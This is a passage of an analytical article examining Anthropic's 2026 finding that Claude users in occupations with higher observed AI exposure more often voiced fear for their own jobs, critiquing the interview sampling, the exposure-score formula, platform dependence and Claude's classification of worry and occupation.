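# Job-loss worry and Claude usage by occupation in Anthropic's survey of 81,000 users

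## The interviews, the usage records and the finding

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, by Maxim Massenkoff and Saffron Huang. It found that Claude users in occupations where Claude does more of the work were more likely to say that AI threatened their own job. This worry was three times as common among people in the most exposed quarter as among those in the least exposed quarter. Software engineers voiced it more than elementary school teachers did, and coding is also the kind of work where people use Claude most.

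"Exposed" here refers to observed exposure, Anthropic's score for the share of an occupation's work that Claude is seen doing in work settings. Anthropic computes it from records of what people ask Claude to do. The data on worry come from a separate source, a large set of interviews in which Claude users talked about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Some feared displacement, meaning the loss of a job, or of much of its work, to AI. One software engineer reported being "100% concerned, pretty much 24/7 concerned" about it.

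The comparison combines two datasets that Anthropic gathered for different purposes, and neither was designed to test whether workers judge their own prospects well.

### The December interviews

The interviews began on 4 December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews, and opened a week-long study. In that week 80,508 people completed an interview, hence the rounded figure of 81,000. Anthropic's first report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, came out on 18 March 2026 and covered hopes and fears of every kind, from medical diagnosis to loneliness. Huang led that project. Massenkoff led the economic analysis, which came out on 22 April 2026. It combined the existing interviews with the observed exposure score, which Massenkoff had already devised with a colleague, Peter McCrory.

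Two other Anthropic projects are easy to confuse with this one. The December announcement also described a trial of the interviewer on 1,250 professionals, who are not part of the 80,508. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworking platforms, and they filled in a questionnaire about their occupation. On the same day as the April analysis, Anthropic (2026) launched the Economic Index Survey, which asks a small random sample of Claude users each month about their work, the changes they have noticed in it and what they expect over the next year. Its first results, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, link about 9,700 respondents to their own Claude sessions. The April analysis had no such link and instead gave each interviewee the score of an occupation.

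Anthropic used a pop-up window to invite people to a 10-to-15-minute interview if they had a personal Claude.ai account that was at least two weeks old, whether on the free plan or the paid Pro or Max plans. People from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, but about 23,000 of them lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, compared with roughly 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

The interviewer asked a short list of set questions and could improvise follow-ups after each answer. *What do you want from AI?*, in the newsletter hybridhorizons, paraphrases the set questions: what people had last used AI for, what it would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether it had ever taken a step towards that vision, and what they were afraid might go wrong. When people began by talking about productivity, for instance, the interviewer asked what the productivity was for, and many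 then turned to something outside work, such as time with their families.

None of the set questions asked about occupation or job loss. The question that drew out most of the fears was more abstract than the paraphrase suggests. According to Anthropic, the interviewer asked whether AI might develop in a way that went against the person's vision or values. A teacher who had doubts about the future of teaching might well answer by mentioning misinformation or pupils who no longer think for themselves. According to hybridhorizons, 88.1% of interviewees gave a substantive answer about their concerns, compared with 97.6% for the question about their vision.

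This makes the overall level of worry hard to interpret. About one fifth of the interviewees raised economic displacement in some form. In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, conducted in November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job losses from AI. Differences between the two populations may explain some of the gap, but part of it probably arises because people don't mention all their fears in a 15-minute interview. A low rate of worry in an occupation may therefore mean that its members are calm, or only that they talked about other things.

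According to Anthropic's help page on the December sessions, Claude could draw on earlier conversations during the interview if the person had switched on its memory feature. Claude might have steered towards work more readily if those conversations contained months of coding requests than if they contained recipes and holiday plans. It is unclear whether this happened often enough to matter, but it would bias the results towards the finding, because work would come up more often with people who use Claude for work.

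### Who was missing

The interviewer did not run on Anthropic's commercial products, including Claude for Work, the version that companies buy for their staff, so people who used Claude only through an employer's account could not take part. Neither could people who do not use Claude. The data include only people who saw the pop-up and chose to take part.

The Decoder's *Claude survey*, a news report on the April analysis, emphasizes the absence of enterprise users. On productivity, it argues that people who take up Claude on their own initiative are more likely to report new abilities, and to keep the gains, than people whose employer gave them the tool to get existing work done faster. The absence also matters for the findings on worry, though the direction of its effect is less clear. Employees whose company has brought in Claude may know best what management plans to do with it. They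 could be more frightened than the people in the sample, or reassured because little has happened.

A bias that was the same in every occupation would have little effect on the comparison between occupations. If Claude users in every line of work were, say, a third less worried than their colleagues, the rates would all be too low, but software engineers would still rank above teachers. The comparison could mislead if selection works differently from one occupation to the next. Software engineers with Claude accounts are by now fairly typical of their profession, but elementary school teachers who have an account and also agree to be interviewed about AI by an AI may be quite unlike other teachers. If these teachers are unusually keen on the technology, their low rate of worry is weak evidence about teachers in general.

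The later Economic Index Survey, which drew on the same kind of account holder, gives some idea of how lopsided the user base is. Anthropic reported that about 30% of its respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employment. That survey dropped infrequent users, so the December interviews may have covered a somewhat broader mix of occupations.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

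The usage data in the comparison comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, an ongoing project in which Anthropic publishes statistics on what people use Claude for. Its public site breaks usage down by US state and by hundreds of occupations, and separates tasks people work through with Claude from tasks they hand over to it.

Anthropic links chats to occupations by treating each occupation as a bundle of tasks, as labour economists have done for decades. New technology seldom takes over a whole job at once, so a job's exposure depends on the share of its tasks that the technology can take over. Anthropic gives the example of teaching in the paper that introduced observed exposure. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so teachers count as less exposed than people who could do their entire job remotely.

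The list of tasks comes from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes around 800 occupations. It contains about 20,000 tasks (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025, *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*). Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to these tasks and credits each task to the occupation that typically performs it, so a request to fix a bug counts toward software occupations. The score also depends on, among other things, how much of the occupation's working time these tasks fill and whether people delegate them outright.

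The usage records identify tasks rather than people, which affects the April finding. One interviewee, a delivery driver, used Claude to start an e-commerce business. That person is a delivery driver in the interviews, but in the usage records a request for help with the shop's website would look like a web developer's work and would not raise the exposure of delivery drivers. "Occupation" therefore means a person's job in the interviews and the kind of work a request resembles in the usage records. The two are mostly the same for software engineers but differ for people with side projects.

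The second consequence is that everyone in the comparison is assigned an American task list, because O*NET describes American jobs. Fewer than three in ten interviewees lived in North America, and a bookkeeper in Lagos may spend the day differently from one in Ohio. The resulting errors probably weaken the measured relation between worry and exposure rather than create one, since there is no obvious reason for them to correlate with people's fears.

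### Anthropic's interpretation

Massenkoff and Huang interpreted the result fairly confidently, writing that people's intuitions "track the usage data", meaning that people worry most about AI in the jobs where Claude does the most work. Elsewhere in the same analysis they were more guarded, calling the result initial evidence, consistent with people being broadly aware of how AI is spreading and what it might do.

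The guarded version is better. Average worry and usage rise together across occupations, but this would hold whether people were watching the spread of AI closely or repeating what everyone in their trade says. Anthropic also describes observed exposure as its "measure of AI displacement risk", which makes agreement with the score sound like agreement with the facts about who will lose work. The score measures usage, and the interviews cannot show whether heavy use of Claude in an occupation leads to fewer jobs there.

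The authors listed caveats of their own:

- The sample consists of people with personal accounts who chose to respond, and they may be more inclined than others to see the benefits of AI as flowing to themselves.
- The interviewer did not ask directly about many of the things the analysis measures. Anthropic had Claude infer occupation, career stage and other traits from context, and those inferences could be wrong.
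- Because the interviews were open-ended, the measures depend on what people happened to mention. The authors want structured surveys to confirm the findings.

The last two weaken the comparison between engineers and teachers the most, because they affect both who counts as an engineer and who counts as worried.

In its March report, Anthropic stated that worry about displacement "is spread fairly evenly across job categories", but a month later it found a clear gradient across occupations in the same interviews. The two statements can both be true, because Anthropic measured different things. In March it counted anyone who discussed economic displacement at some length, 18% of interviewees, and compared broad groups such as freelancers, business owners and employees of institutions. In April it counted only people who thought their own role was at risk, now or soon, and ranked specific occupations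 by exposure. A difference between programmers and teachers can easily disappear when both are counted as employees. If these differences in method explain the discrepancy, the April finding is about fear for one's own position and should not be applied to unease about AI and work in general.

How to interpret the finding depends on three questions. The first is what the two measures capture, since one comes from an automated reading of chats and the other from an automated reading of interviews. The second is why they agree. People may be observing what AI does in their own jobs, but they may also be picking up the mood of their profession, or talking about job loss more because they use Claude for work. The third is whether the worry is accurate, which requires evidence on hiring and unemployment from outside Anthropic's chats and interviews.

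## How Claude usage becomes an exposure score

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI* on 5 March 2026, a few weeks before the comparison with job-loss worry. They wanted to identify vulnerable jobs before losses show up in employment statistics, and they had reason to distrust judgements based on job descriptions alone. A prominent attempt to identify US jobs that companies could move abroad had marked roughly a quarter of them as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs still showed healthy growth. They therefore combined a similar judgement, about what a language model could do, with records of what people use Claude for.

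### Which tasks count

The records come from two samples of Claude traffic, one from August and one from November 2025, shortly before the December interviews. They include conversations on Claude.ai and requests through Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. The score therefore reflects some business use that the interviews didn't cover.

To match a record to a task in O*NET, Anthropic's software places conversations and task descriptions in a mathematical space where similar meanings lie close together, and picks the nearest task (Yin and Ogut, 2026). The nearest task can still be a poor fit. *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut's study of exposure scores built from AI platforms' records, cites a finding by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues that more than 15% of OpenAI's chats were matched to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of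 workers are in occupations that list this task. Claude's records probably contain similar errors, which would inflate the scores of occupations with a generically worded task. Massenkoff and McCrory deal with a related problem, tasks nearly identical in meaning, by splitting the count between them.

A task must then pass two tests, and the first concerns feasibility. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published *GPTs are GPTs*, which rated O*NET tasks by whether a large language model could at least halve the time they take without loss of quality:

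- A rating of 1 means that the model could do this on its own.
- A rating of 0.5 means that it could do so only with extra software, for example to look up information or process images.
- A rating of 0 means that it could not do so either way.

These ratings came from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They assumed a model that could process no more than 2,000 words at once and had no information about recent events. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the average rating of its tasks.

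Observed exposure uses these ratings only to exclude tasks. A task rated 0 scores zero however often people bring it to Claude, while tasks rated 0.5 and 1 are treated the same. This excludes little actual usage. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 68% of Claude usage fell on tasks rated 1 and only 3% on tasks rated 0, which is also decent evidence that the ratings were sensible. But the ratings date from 2023, so if Claude has since become good at a task that GPT-4 rated 0, the score will not reflect it. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the ratings could use an update.

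The second test is whether people use Claude for the task at work. Anthropic sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and only work counts here. A task needs at least 100 work-related uses, according to the March paper's technical appendix, as described in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). That is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies around four million records in all. Few tasks pass both tests. Of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to Anthropic's data, 7.6% had a score above zero.

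### From tasks to occupations

A task that passes gets a score between 0.5, for purely augmentative use, and 1, for purely automated use. In its June report, Anthropic counts a session as automated if the person hands over the job with little further input, for instance by asking for a translation, or by asking for an email to be edited and then for a more casual tone. Use through the API also raises the score, because software often calls Claude without anyone working alongside it.

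The last step is to average across an occupation's tasks, giving more weight to those that take more time. O*NET does not record hours per task, so Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate them. Language models therefore supplied both the feasibility ratings and the time estimates. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports that the results barely depend on the time weights.

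In symbols, the appendix formula comes to this:

A task's score is r = 0.5 + 0.5 × a if the task has at least 100 work-related uses and a feasibility rating of 0.5 or 1; otherwise, r = 0. An occupation's score is R = Σ(w × r) ÷ Σw, summed over its tasks.

Here a is the share of the task's use that is automated, and w is the time the task takes up. An invented job in a customer relations office shows the arithmetic:

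| Task | Share of time | How people use Claude for it | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine enquiries | 50% | Automated | 1 | 50 points |
| Analysing complaints | 30% | Augmentative | 0.5 | 15 points |
| Visiting customers | 20% | Too little use to count | 0 | 0 points |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 65% |

Real tasks usually involve both automated and augmentative use. If use for routine enquiries were split evenly between the two, that task would score 0.75 and the job's exposure would be 52.5%.

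The amount of use affects a task's score only through the threshold of 100 work-related uses. A task with 99 uses scores zero and a task with 100 scores at least 0.5, but a task with 100,000 scores no higher than one with 100 if the automated share is the same. An occupation's score also doesn't translate directly into a share of working time, because use that isn't automated gets half weight. Workers in an occupation that scores 30% might spend 30% of their time on tasks that people fully automate with Claude, or 60% on tasks where people only work alongside it. A score above 50% is possible only if some of the use is automated.

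A task's score shows that people have begun to use Claude for the task, and how they use it, but gives little idea of how much of the task has moved to AI. A score of 0.5 requires only 100 work-related uses among four million records, and if people carry out the task millions of times a day, Claude's share of the total could be tiny. Steele and Cruz therefore go too far when they suggest reading the score as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling in late 2025.

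### Scores by occupation

Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%. By the reasoning above, tasks that people bring to Claude must take up at least three quarters of a programmer's time, and at least about half of that use must be automated. Customer service representatives follow at 70%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Data entry keyers, who copy information from documents into computers, are at 67%.

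High scores are rare. *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*, a website that displays the published data, lists 756 occupations, with an average score of 7.7%. Only 35 reach 40%, and 411, more than half, score zero. Massenkoff and McCrory put the share of workers in zero-score occupations at 30%, so these occupations must employ fewer people on average than the rest. They include cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers.

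The gap between observed and theoretical exposure is wide even where people use Claude most. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group have a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. That is probably right, but the half weight accounts for part of the gap. With a score of 33%, the tasks people use Claude for could fill anywhere from a third to two thirds of the group's working time.

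The April report singles out software engineers and elementary school teachers but doesn't give a score for either. Anthropic has published the scores for individual occupations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The programmers' 75% shouldn't be applied to software engineers, because US statistics separate computer programmers from software developers, and most people who call themselves software engineers belong to the second, much larger occupation. Their wider occupational group averages 33%, weighted by employment, so many occupations in it must score far below programmers.

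### What the score is mistaken for

The records count uses of Claude, some of which involve nobody in the occupation, so a score of 75% for programmers does not mean that three quarters of them use Claude or any other AI. Customer service representatives score so highly because their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, where a company's software may be answering customers through Claude. A representative at that company may never have opened a chatbot. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026), which relates AI exposure to working conditions, accordingly classes observed exposure as a hybrid of feasibility and usage.

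Surveys can measure how many workers use AI, and their results look quite different from usage-based scores. Yin and Ogut compared several of these scores with a national US survey in which workers reported whether they used AI at work. No score had a correlation above 0.41 with the survey, where 1 would mean identical rankings of occupations.

The score also doesn't describe any one person's use. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so a programmer who refuses to use AI is at 75%, and a cook who plans every menu with Claude is at zero. This matters for the April comparison, which relates each person's own fears to the exposure score of their occupation.

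Observed exposure also differs from theoretical exposure, which measures what AI could do, and the two can differ completely for a single task. GPT-4 gave the top rating to authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed this up, but they have never seen Claude do it. A feasible task can be missing from Claude's data because of the law, the available software or the need for a human check. It can also be missing because workers use other products. Many lawyers, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, use specialist legal services, and Claude's data doesn't include work done there. A zero may therefore mean that AI is no help with a task, that workers have been slow to adopt it, or that they use another product. When Anthropic later asked Claude users how much of their work AI could do, they gave a higher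 share than their occupation's observed exposure.

Theoretical exposure can err in the opposite direction, by being too high. For example, Mouchel and colleagues doubt the 48% score for general pediatricians because it takes little account of how much of their work is done in person with patients.

The formula behind the 75% doesn't include job losses, so the score isn't the chance of losing one's job, even though Anthropic labels it "displacement risk". Several further steps lie between exposure and job loss, and economists disagree about all of them. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment may respond only once AI is used in every task of a job. In that case, the 20% of the invented job spent visiting customers could protect the whole job. Menaka Hampole and colleagues argue that higher average exposure lowers the demand for labour, but that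 exposure concentrated in a few tasks can offset this. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that much depends on which tasks remain. As Steele and Cruz summarize their argument, automating the expert parts of a job opens it to more people and lowers its pay, while automating the simple parts does the reverse.

Demand can also grow. If AI makes reports cheaper, clients may order more of them, and the occupation that writes them may expand as long as the work still needs people. An average over tasks doesn't account for this. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though they saw tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers.

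The April report adds to the confusion by describing observed exposure as reflecting the percentage of a job's tasks for which Claude is used. This wording leaves out the feasibility gate, the restriction to work, the threshold and both sets of weights. In the invented job, people use Claude for two of the three tasks (67%), which take up 80% of the working time. The March definition gives a score of 65%, which is close to 67% only by coincidence. If all the use were augmentative, the score would drop to 40%, but the other two figures would not change. The looser wording does little harm when ranking occupations, but it misleads anyone who reads a score as a plain percentage of tasks.

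### The comparison with growth projections

To check their measure against an outside source, Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) employment projections for every occupation from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth over the decade was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. Theoretical exposure alone showed no such relation, which suggests that the usage records added information.

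The relation is weak, as Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge. On the fitted line, an occupation with 75% exposure grows 4.5 points less over ten years than one with zero, and individual occupations fall far from the line. Software developers and computer programmers bring much the same work to Claude, but the bureau expects employment to grow in one occupation and shrink in the other. Developers stand out in the paper's chart with projected growth of around 15%, according to Dominguez (2026) in the newsletter The AI Corner. The projection for programmers is a fall of 6%, according to the news site TechInformed.

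It is also unclear what a closer match would have proved, because the projections are only forecasts. The March paper notes that the government's past forecasts added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends. If the bureau's analysts considered AI when they made the latest projections, the check shows that two groups of economists have similar expectations. That agreement is useful, but it falls far short of showing that exposed jobs disappear.

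### Dependence on the platform

Researchers have begun to treat such scores as fixed traits of occupations, like the physical strength a job requires. Yin and Ogut tested this assumption with US census survey data containing 13.1 million yearly worker records from 2015 to 2024. They estimated whether employment in more exposed occupations changed differently after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Then they repeated the estimate with ten versions of exposure, built from various releases of Claude data and from Microsoft's Copilot, changing nothing else. If exposure were a stable trait, the results should have been roughly the same.

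All ten versions linked higher exposure to lower employment, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Yin and Ogut also rebuilt Anthropic's score from Claude's consumer traffic alone and then from its business traffic alone. The consumer version again linked higher exposure to lower employment. The business version linked it to higher employment in every release they compared, although these estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero. The reversal is therefore uncertain, but it is still a concern because both versions used the same model and the same method of matching conversations to tasks.

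Yin and Ogut attribute the instability to differences in who uses each product. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. To correct for this, Yin and Ogut rescaled each occupation from its share of Claude's traffic to its share of the workforce. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replaced statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries as the most exposed occupations, and the estimated effect on employment nearly disappeared.

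The comparison with growth projections suffered as well. Yin and Ogut measured it per standard deviation, a typical distance between an occupation's score and the average, which is about 12 points here. They started from 0.70 percentage points less growth per standard deviation, in line with the March result, and ended at 0.38 after rescaling. When they replaced Anthropic's score with other measures altogether, even the direction was no longer stable:

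| Measure of exposure | Projected growth over ten years, per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's score | 0.70 points lower |
| Anthropic's score, rescaled to the workforce | 0.38 points lower |
| Microsoft Copilot usage | 1.50 points lower |
| ChatGPT usage | 1.74 points higher |
| Workers' own reports of using AI at work | 1.67 points higher |

The last row gives the most reason to doubt that observed exposure forecasts decline. The government expects more growth in occupations where more people say they use AI at work. This could be because AI use is common in professions that are expanding anyway, but then the negative relation in the March paper could also reflect existing trends rather than an effect of AI.

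These results warrant some caution. The Copilot and ChatGPT rows use each occupation's raw presence on the platform, without the feasibility gate or the extra weight for automated use, so they do not apply Anthropic's measure to another platform. Yin and Ogut also decline to treat the spread as a range for the true effect.

Yin and Ogut describe Anthropic's score as weighting the feasibility ratings by each occupation's share of conversations, so having many programmers on Claude raises the programmers' score. In the formula that Mouchel and colleagues reproduce, more users can help a task reach the threshold of 100 uses but make no difference after that. The rescaling, which divides the score by the number of users, would then probably remove too much, and the drop from 0.70 to 0.38 may overstate the problem.

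The central criticism still holds, because which tasks reach 100 uses depends on who uses Claude. A task that is common in the workforce but rare among Claude users can stay at zero even if AI would be just as useful for it. The user base also changes. Yin and Ogut ranked occupations by their share of Claude conversations in December 2024 and again fourteen months later, and 42% of them had moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Massenkoff and McCrory report that their ranking hardly changes under other reasonable choices, such as a different weight for automated use, but those checks all use Claude's records and can't show how the ranking would look with another platform's data.

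Basing exposure on Claude usage is less of a drawback for the comparison with worry than for the comparison with national employment, because the interviewees were Claude users and the usage samples date from the months just before their interviews. However, the measure can miss exposure in occupations that encounter AI mainly through other products. A lawyer who sees a specialist legal service take over document review may have good reason to fear job loss and still belong to an occupation that barely appears in Claude's data. Such cases would weaken the agreement between worry and observed exposure.

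## How worry about job loss was read from the interviews

Anthropic compared observed exposure with the number of people who feared for their own job. The interviews did not ask about this fear, so Claude read the finished interviews and looked for passages in which people indicated that AI put their own role at risk. Claude also inferred people's occupations, as far as it could, from what they mentioned.

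Both steps involve judgement, and some of the likely errors depend on how a person uses AI. Those errors matter most here because the exposure score is itself a measure of usage.

### The questions people answered

Two participants have put their full transcripts online. One, who writes code for a startup, published an interview from 9 December 2025 in the blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The other posted a transcript under the title *what the ai*. The set questions are almost identical in both, from the first, about when the participant last used an AI chatbot, to one about whether AI might develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Participants could add anything they liked at the end.

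The interviewer did not ask either participant what they did for a living or whether they expected to keep doing it, even in its follow-up questions. It also began by asking them not to share personal information, which may have led some people to leave out details about their work.

The question about concerns refers back to the person's vision, so people tend to answer with the opposite of what they hope for. The startup participant wanted to direct AI like the conductor of an orchestra, and disliked tools that need little direction. The participant in *what the ai* wanted help with 3D models for indie games, and objected to AI-generated art that leaves people out. Both talked about AI replacing human work, but neither said their own job was in danger.

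The interviewer asked the startup participant what it would mean for their "work or identity" if careful instructions stopped mattering, and they described becoming the AI's "human button pusher". That could be a fear of losing their job or of keeping one that has become pointless. Earlier in the interview, they had said that AI was nowhere near replacing large parts of the economy. Two transcripts out of 80,508 can't show how common such cases are, but Claude had to classify interviews like these without a direct answer about job loss.

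### Perceived job threat and the broader figures

In the April report, Anthropic recorded a perceived job threat if a person said that AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their role, or was likely to do so in the near term. Claude had to identify and interpret direct quotations, which is a sensible safeguard because a researcher can check the label against the person's own words.

The definition is much narrower than the other figures on economic worry that Anthropic published from the same interviews:

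| Figure | Share of interviewees | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy (March) | 22.3% | Any concern about displacement, unemployment, inequality, stagnant wages or other harm to workers or the economy |
| Economic displacement (March) | 18% | Substantial discussion of displacement anywhere in the interview |
| Economic displacement (April) | About 20% | Concern about displacement, whether of oneself or of others |
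| Perceived job threat (April) | Plotted by occupation | A threat to the person's own role, now or soon |

The 22.3% who worried about jobs and the economy include people who worried only that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor. One person could be counted under several concerns, so 22.3% is not the share who considered jobs their main concern. The figure also includes worries from people with no current job for AI to threaten. One American who was not working compared people today to the horses that cars replaced.

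Anthropic divided the 18% into 4% who had seen displacement and 14% who expected it. The 4% includes both people who had lost work to AI and people who had seen this happen to someone else. The April figure of one fifth lies between the two March figures and is similarly broad.

In the April report, the chart of worry by career stage is titled "Concern about economic displacement" but plots perceived job threat. Readers could mistake it for a breakdown of the one fifth of interviewees who voiced concern about displacement. The report's main text also describes perceived job threat only as AI replacing people's roles, while the definition beneath the chart includes substantial reduction. By that definition, a translator who has lost half their work to AI counts as threatened.

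### Applying the definition to quotations

In the April report, one software developer worried about companies using AI "to replace junior positions". This is concern about displacement, but it is a perceived job threat only if the developer is a junior. Claude would need the developer's career stage to make that distinction, and Anthropic could infer career stage for only about half of the interviewees. Another developer complained that project managers had started assigning harder tickets (bugs and other tasks) since AI arrived. That developer's work had become more difficult, but nothing suggested it was disappearing.

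Other quotations could be classified either way. A market researcher said that "in the future AI may replace my work". The threat is to the person's own role, but "may" is weaker than "likely" and "in the future" could mean any time. The software engineer who was worried "pretty much 24/7" feared losing the job "eventually". On a strict reading, this engineer, one of the most frightened people in the report, doesn't meet the definition because the threat isn't near.

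People who have already lost work are also hard to classify. A technical support specialist quoted in the March report had lost a job in May because the company wanted to replace them with an AI system, and a writer said much the same about an "old job". If they have since found work that AI doesn't threaten, it is unclear whether to count the old role or the new one, and which occupation to assign them. Freelancers have no single role to lose, so Claude must decide how many missing commissions amount to a substantial reduction. The March report found that 17% of freelance creatives had already seen AI make their living less secure.

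If the classifier tended to count borderline statements as worry about job loss, it would raise the measured level of worry and could also steepen the gradient across occupations. Software developers probably talk about the automation of software more than teachers talk about the automation of teaching, so they would make more borderline statements, and more of them would be counted as worried.

Anthropic has tested similar classifiers against human judgement, though for other purposes. In a June 2025 study, it found that Claude and human raters agreed in 84% to 94% of cases, depending on the category. Those are good results, but high agreement is less reassuring when the classifier is looking for something few people mention. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 interviewees describe a threat to their own role. If Claude finds 45 of them and wrongly flags 30 of the other 950, it classifies 96.5% of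 the interviews correctly. But 40% of the people it flags describe no such threat, and the measured rate is 7.5% instead of 5%.

Answers wrongly read as worry about job loss would make occupations look more alike if they were spread evenly across them. If they cluster among people who talk about automation in general, they push the results toward Anthropic's finding. Requiring a direct quotation should reduce these errors, but a vague quotation can still be misread.

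### Working out people's occupations

Exposure scores are assigned to occupations, so Anthropic also needed to know each person's occupation. Many people mentioned their work in passing or gave details from which Claude could infer it. The first clue often came in their answer to the opening question, which asked about their last use of a chatbot.

The startup participant answered that question with "Writing code for the startup I work at". This shows that the person writes code as part of a job, but they may not be a developer, since founders and designers at startups also write code. The participant in *what the ai* answered "building software" and never said whether anyone paid for it. The rest of the transcript is about personal projects and indie games. This participant could be a professional developer, a student, or someone with an unrelated job who programs in the evenings. The interviewer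 referred to the person's "development work", and a classifier that made the same assumption would label them a software developer.

Software occupations have high exposure because people use Claude for so much coding. If Claude then labels people as developers because they code with AI, their own use of AI places them in an exposed occupation. For these people, the comparison relates worry to what they personally do with AI, rather than to their job's exposure.

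The effect on the results depends on how worried the mislabelled people are. Suppose Claude labels 150 people as developers, but only 100 are developers and the other 50 are hobbyists. Suppose also that 8 of the 100 developers mention a threat to their job. If only one of the hobbyists does so, the measured rate for developers is 6%, and the mistake understates the difference from other occupations. If seven of the hobbyists do, the rate is 10%, and the mistake exaggerates the difference. The higher rate is possible because someone who has watched Claude build an app may well conclude that it could do their office job too.

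In its June report on usage, Anthropic acknowledged that it "can't conclusively identify the jobs" of people from their requests to Claude. One remark about the last thing a person used a chatbot for is hardly better evidence of their job than a request. But an interview usually offers more clues, and Claude could separate jobs from side projects when people gave enough detail. For example, it recognized that one person building a music application was a landscaper.

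The person who said, "I'm a non tech guy but now I'm a full stack developer" (a developer who builds both the visible and the hidden parts of a website) is harder to classify. Entrepreneurs are also hard to classify. Anthropic says the people it placed in management occupations were mostly entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business, so a lone founder who spends the day coding with Claude may have received a score based on the tasks of managers. Such errors put heavy coding use outside the software occupations, so they should partly offset the effect of labelling hobbyists as developers.

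One way to test for mislabelling is to leave out everyone whose occupation Claude had to infer. A summary of the Anthropic report on Fabio Giglietto's website mentions such a check, limited to the roughly 11% of interviewees (about 8,900 people) who explicitly stated their occupation. The summary doesn't give the result, so the check isn't evidence for or against the finding. If worry still rose with exposure in this group, mislabelling could hardly be the main cause. But people who volunteer their occupation are already talking about work, so they may be more likely than others to mention job loss.

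Anthropic could also measure the error directly by having Claude infer the occupations of the professionals in the December pilot from their interviews alone, then comparing its answers with their questionnaire responses. The error rate in the April analysis would probably be higher than the one measured this way, because the pilot interviews were about work and so contain more clues than the interviews with Claude users.

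### Worry that people do not mention

Even if Claude classified every interview perfectly, the data would only show who mentioned a threat to their job. The measured rate is the share of people who feel threatened multiplied by the share of those people who mention it, and either share can differ between occupations.

Suppose that 10% of developers and 10% of teachers feel threatened. If 60% of the threatened developers bring it up but only 20% of the threatened teachers do, the measured rates are 6% and 2%. Developers then appear three times as worried as teachers, although the two groups are equally worried. Other combinations give the same result:

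| Invented case | Developers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal worry, unequal mention | 10% feel threatened, 60% of them mention it: 6% | 10% feel threatened, 20% of them mention it: 2% |
| Unequal worry, equal mention | 15% feel threatened, 40% of them mention it: 6% | 5% feel threatened, 40% of them mention it: 2% |
| Both unequal | 12% feel threatened, 50% of them mention it: 6% | 8% feel threatened, 25% of them mention it: 2% |

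The interviews alone can't distinguish between these cases. Teachers could even be the more worried group. If 20% of them felt threatened and only one in ten of those mentioned it, their measured rate would still be 2%.

People in some occupations were probably more likely than others to mention job loss because of the order and wording of the questions. A developer whose last use of AI was for work starts the interview by talking about work. If the developer's vision for AI is also about work, asking what would go against that vision can easily lead to job loss. A teacher who last used AI to plan a holiday is less likely to bring it up.

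People may also have talked about other worries instead of job loss. Anthropic found that they voiced 2.3 concerns on average, so most left out a good deal. Among teachers, 24% reported signs that AI was weakening people's ability to think, the highest rate of any group, presumably based on what they saw in class. Anthropic also acknowledged that people may have put less effort into the later part of the interview, which included the question about concerns.

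The groups would have to differ greatly in how often they mention worry to produce the whole threefold difference that Anthropic found between the most and least exposed quarters. The third case in the table is more plausible. It assumes that developers really are 1.5 times as likely to be worried, and that the interviews double that ratio.

In the December pilot, the interviewer raised the subject of work with everyone. Anthropic found that 55% of the pilot's general sample of 1,000 professionals expressed anxiety about AI's impact on their future, while 41% said they felt secure. The comparison with the later interviews is rough, because the participants were different and anxiety about the future is a much broader category than perceived job threat. Still, it suggests that many people mention their worries about work only when the conversation is about work.

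The pilot gives less clear evidence of differences between occupations. Creative professionals voiced a lot of concern about AI's impact and scientists relatively little, so occupations probably do differ even when everyone talks about their job. Within the general sample, however, Anthropic described the emotional profiles of different professions as "remarkably uniform". Those profiles covered satisfaction and frustration as well as worry, so they don't show that fear of job loss was uniform.

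### How the wording changes the level

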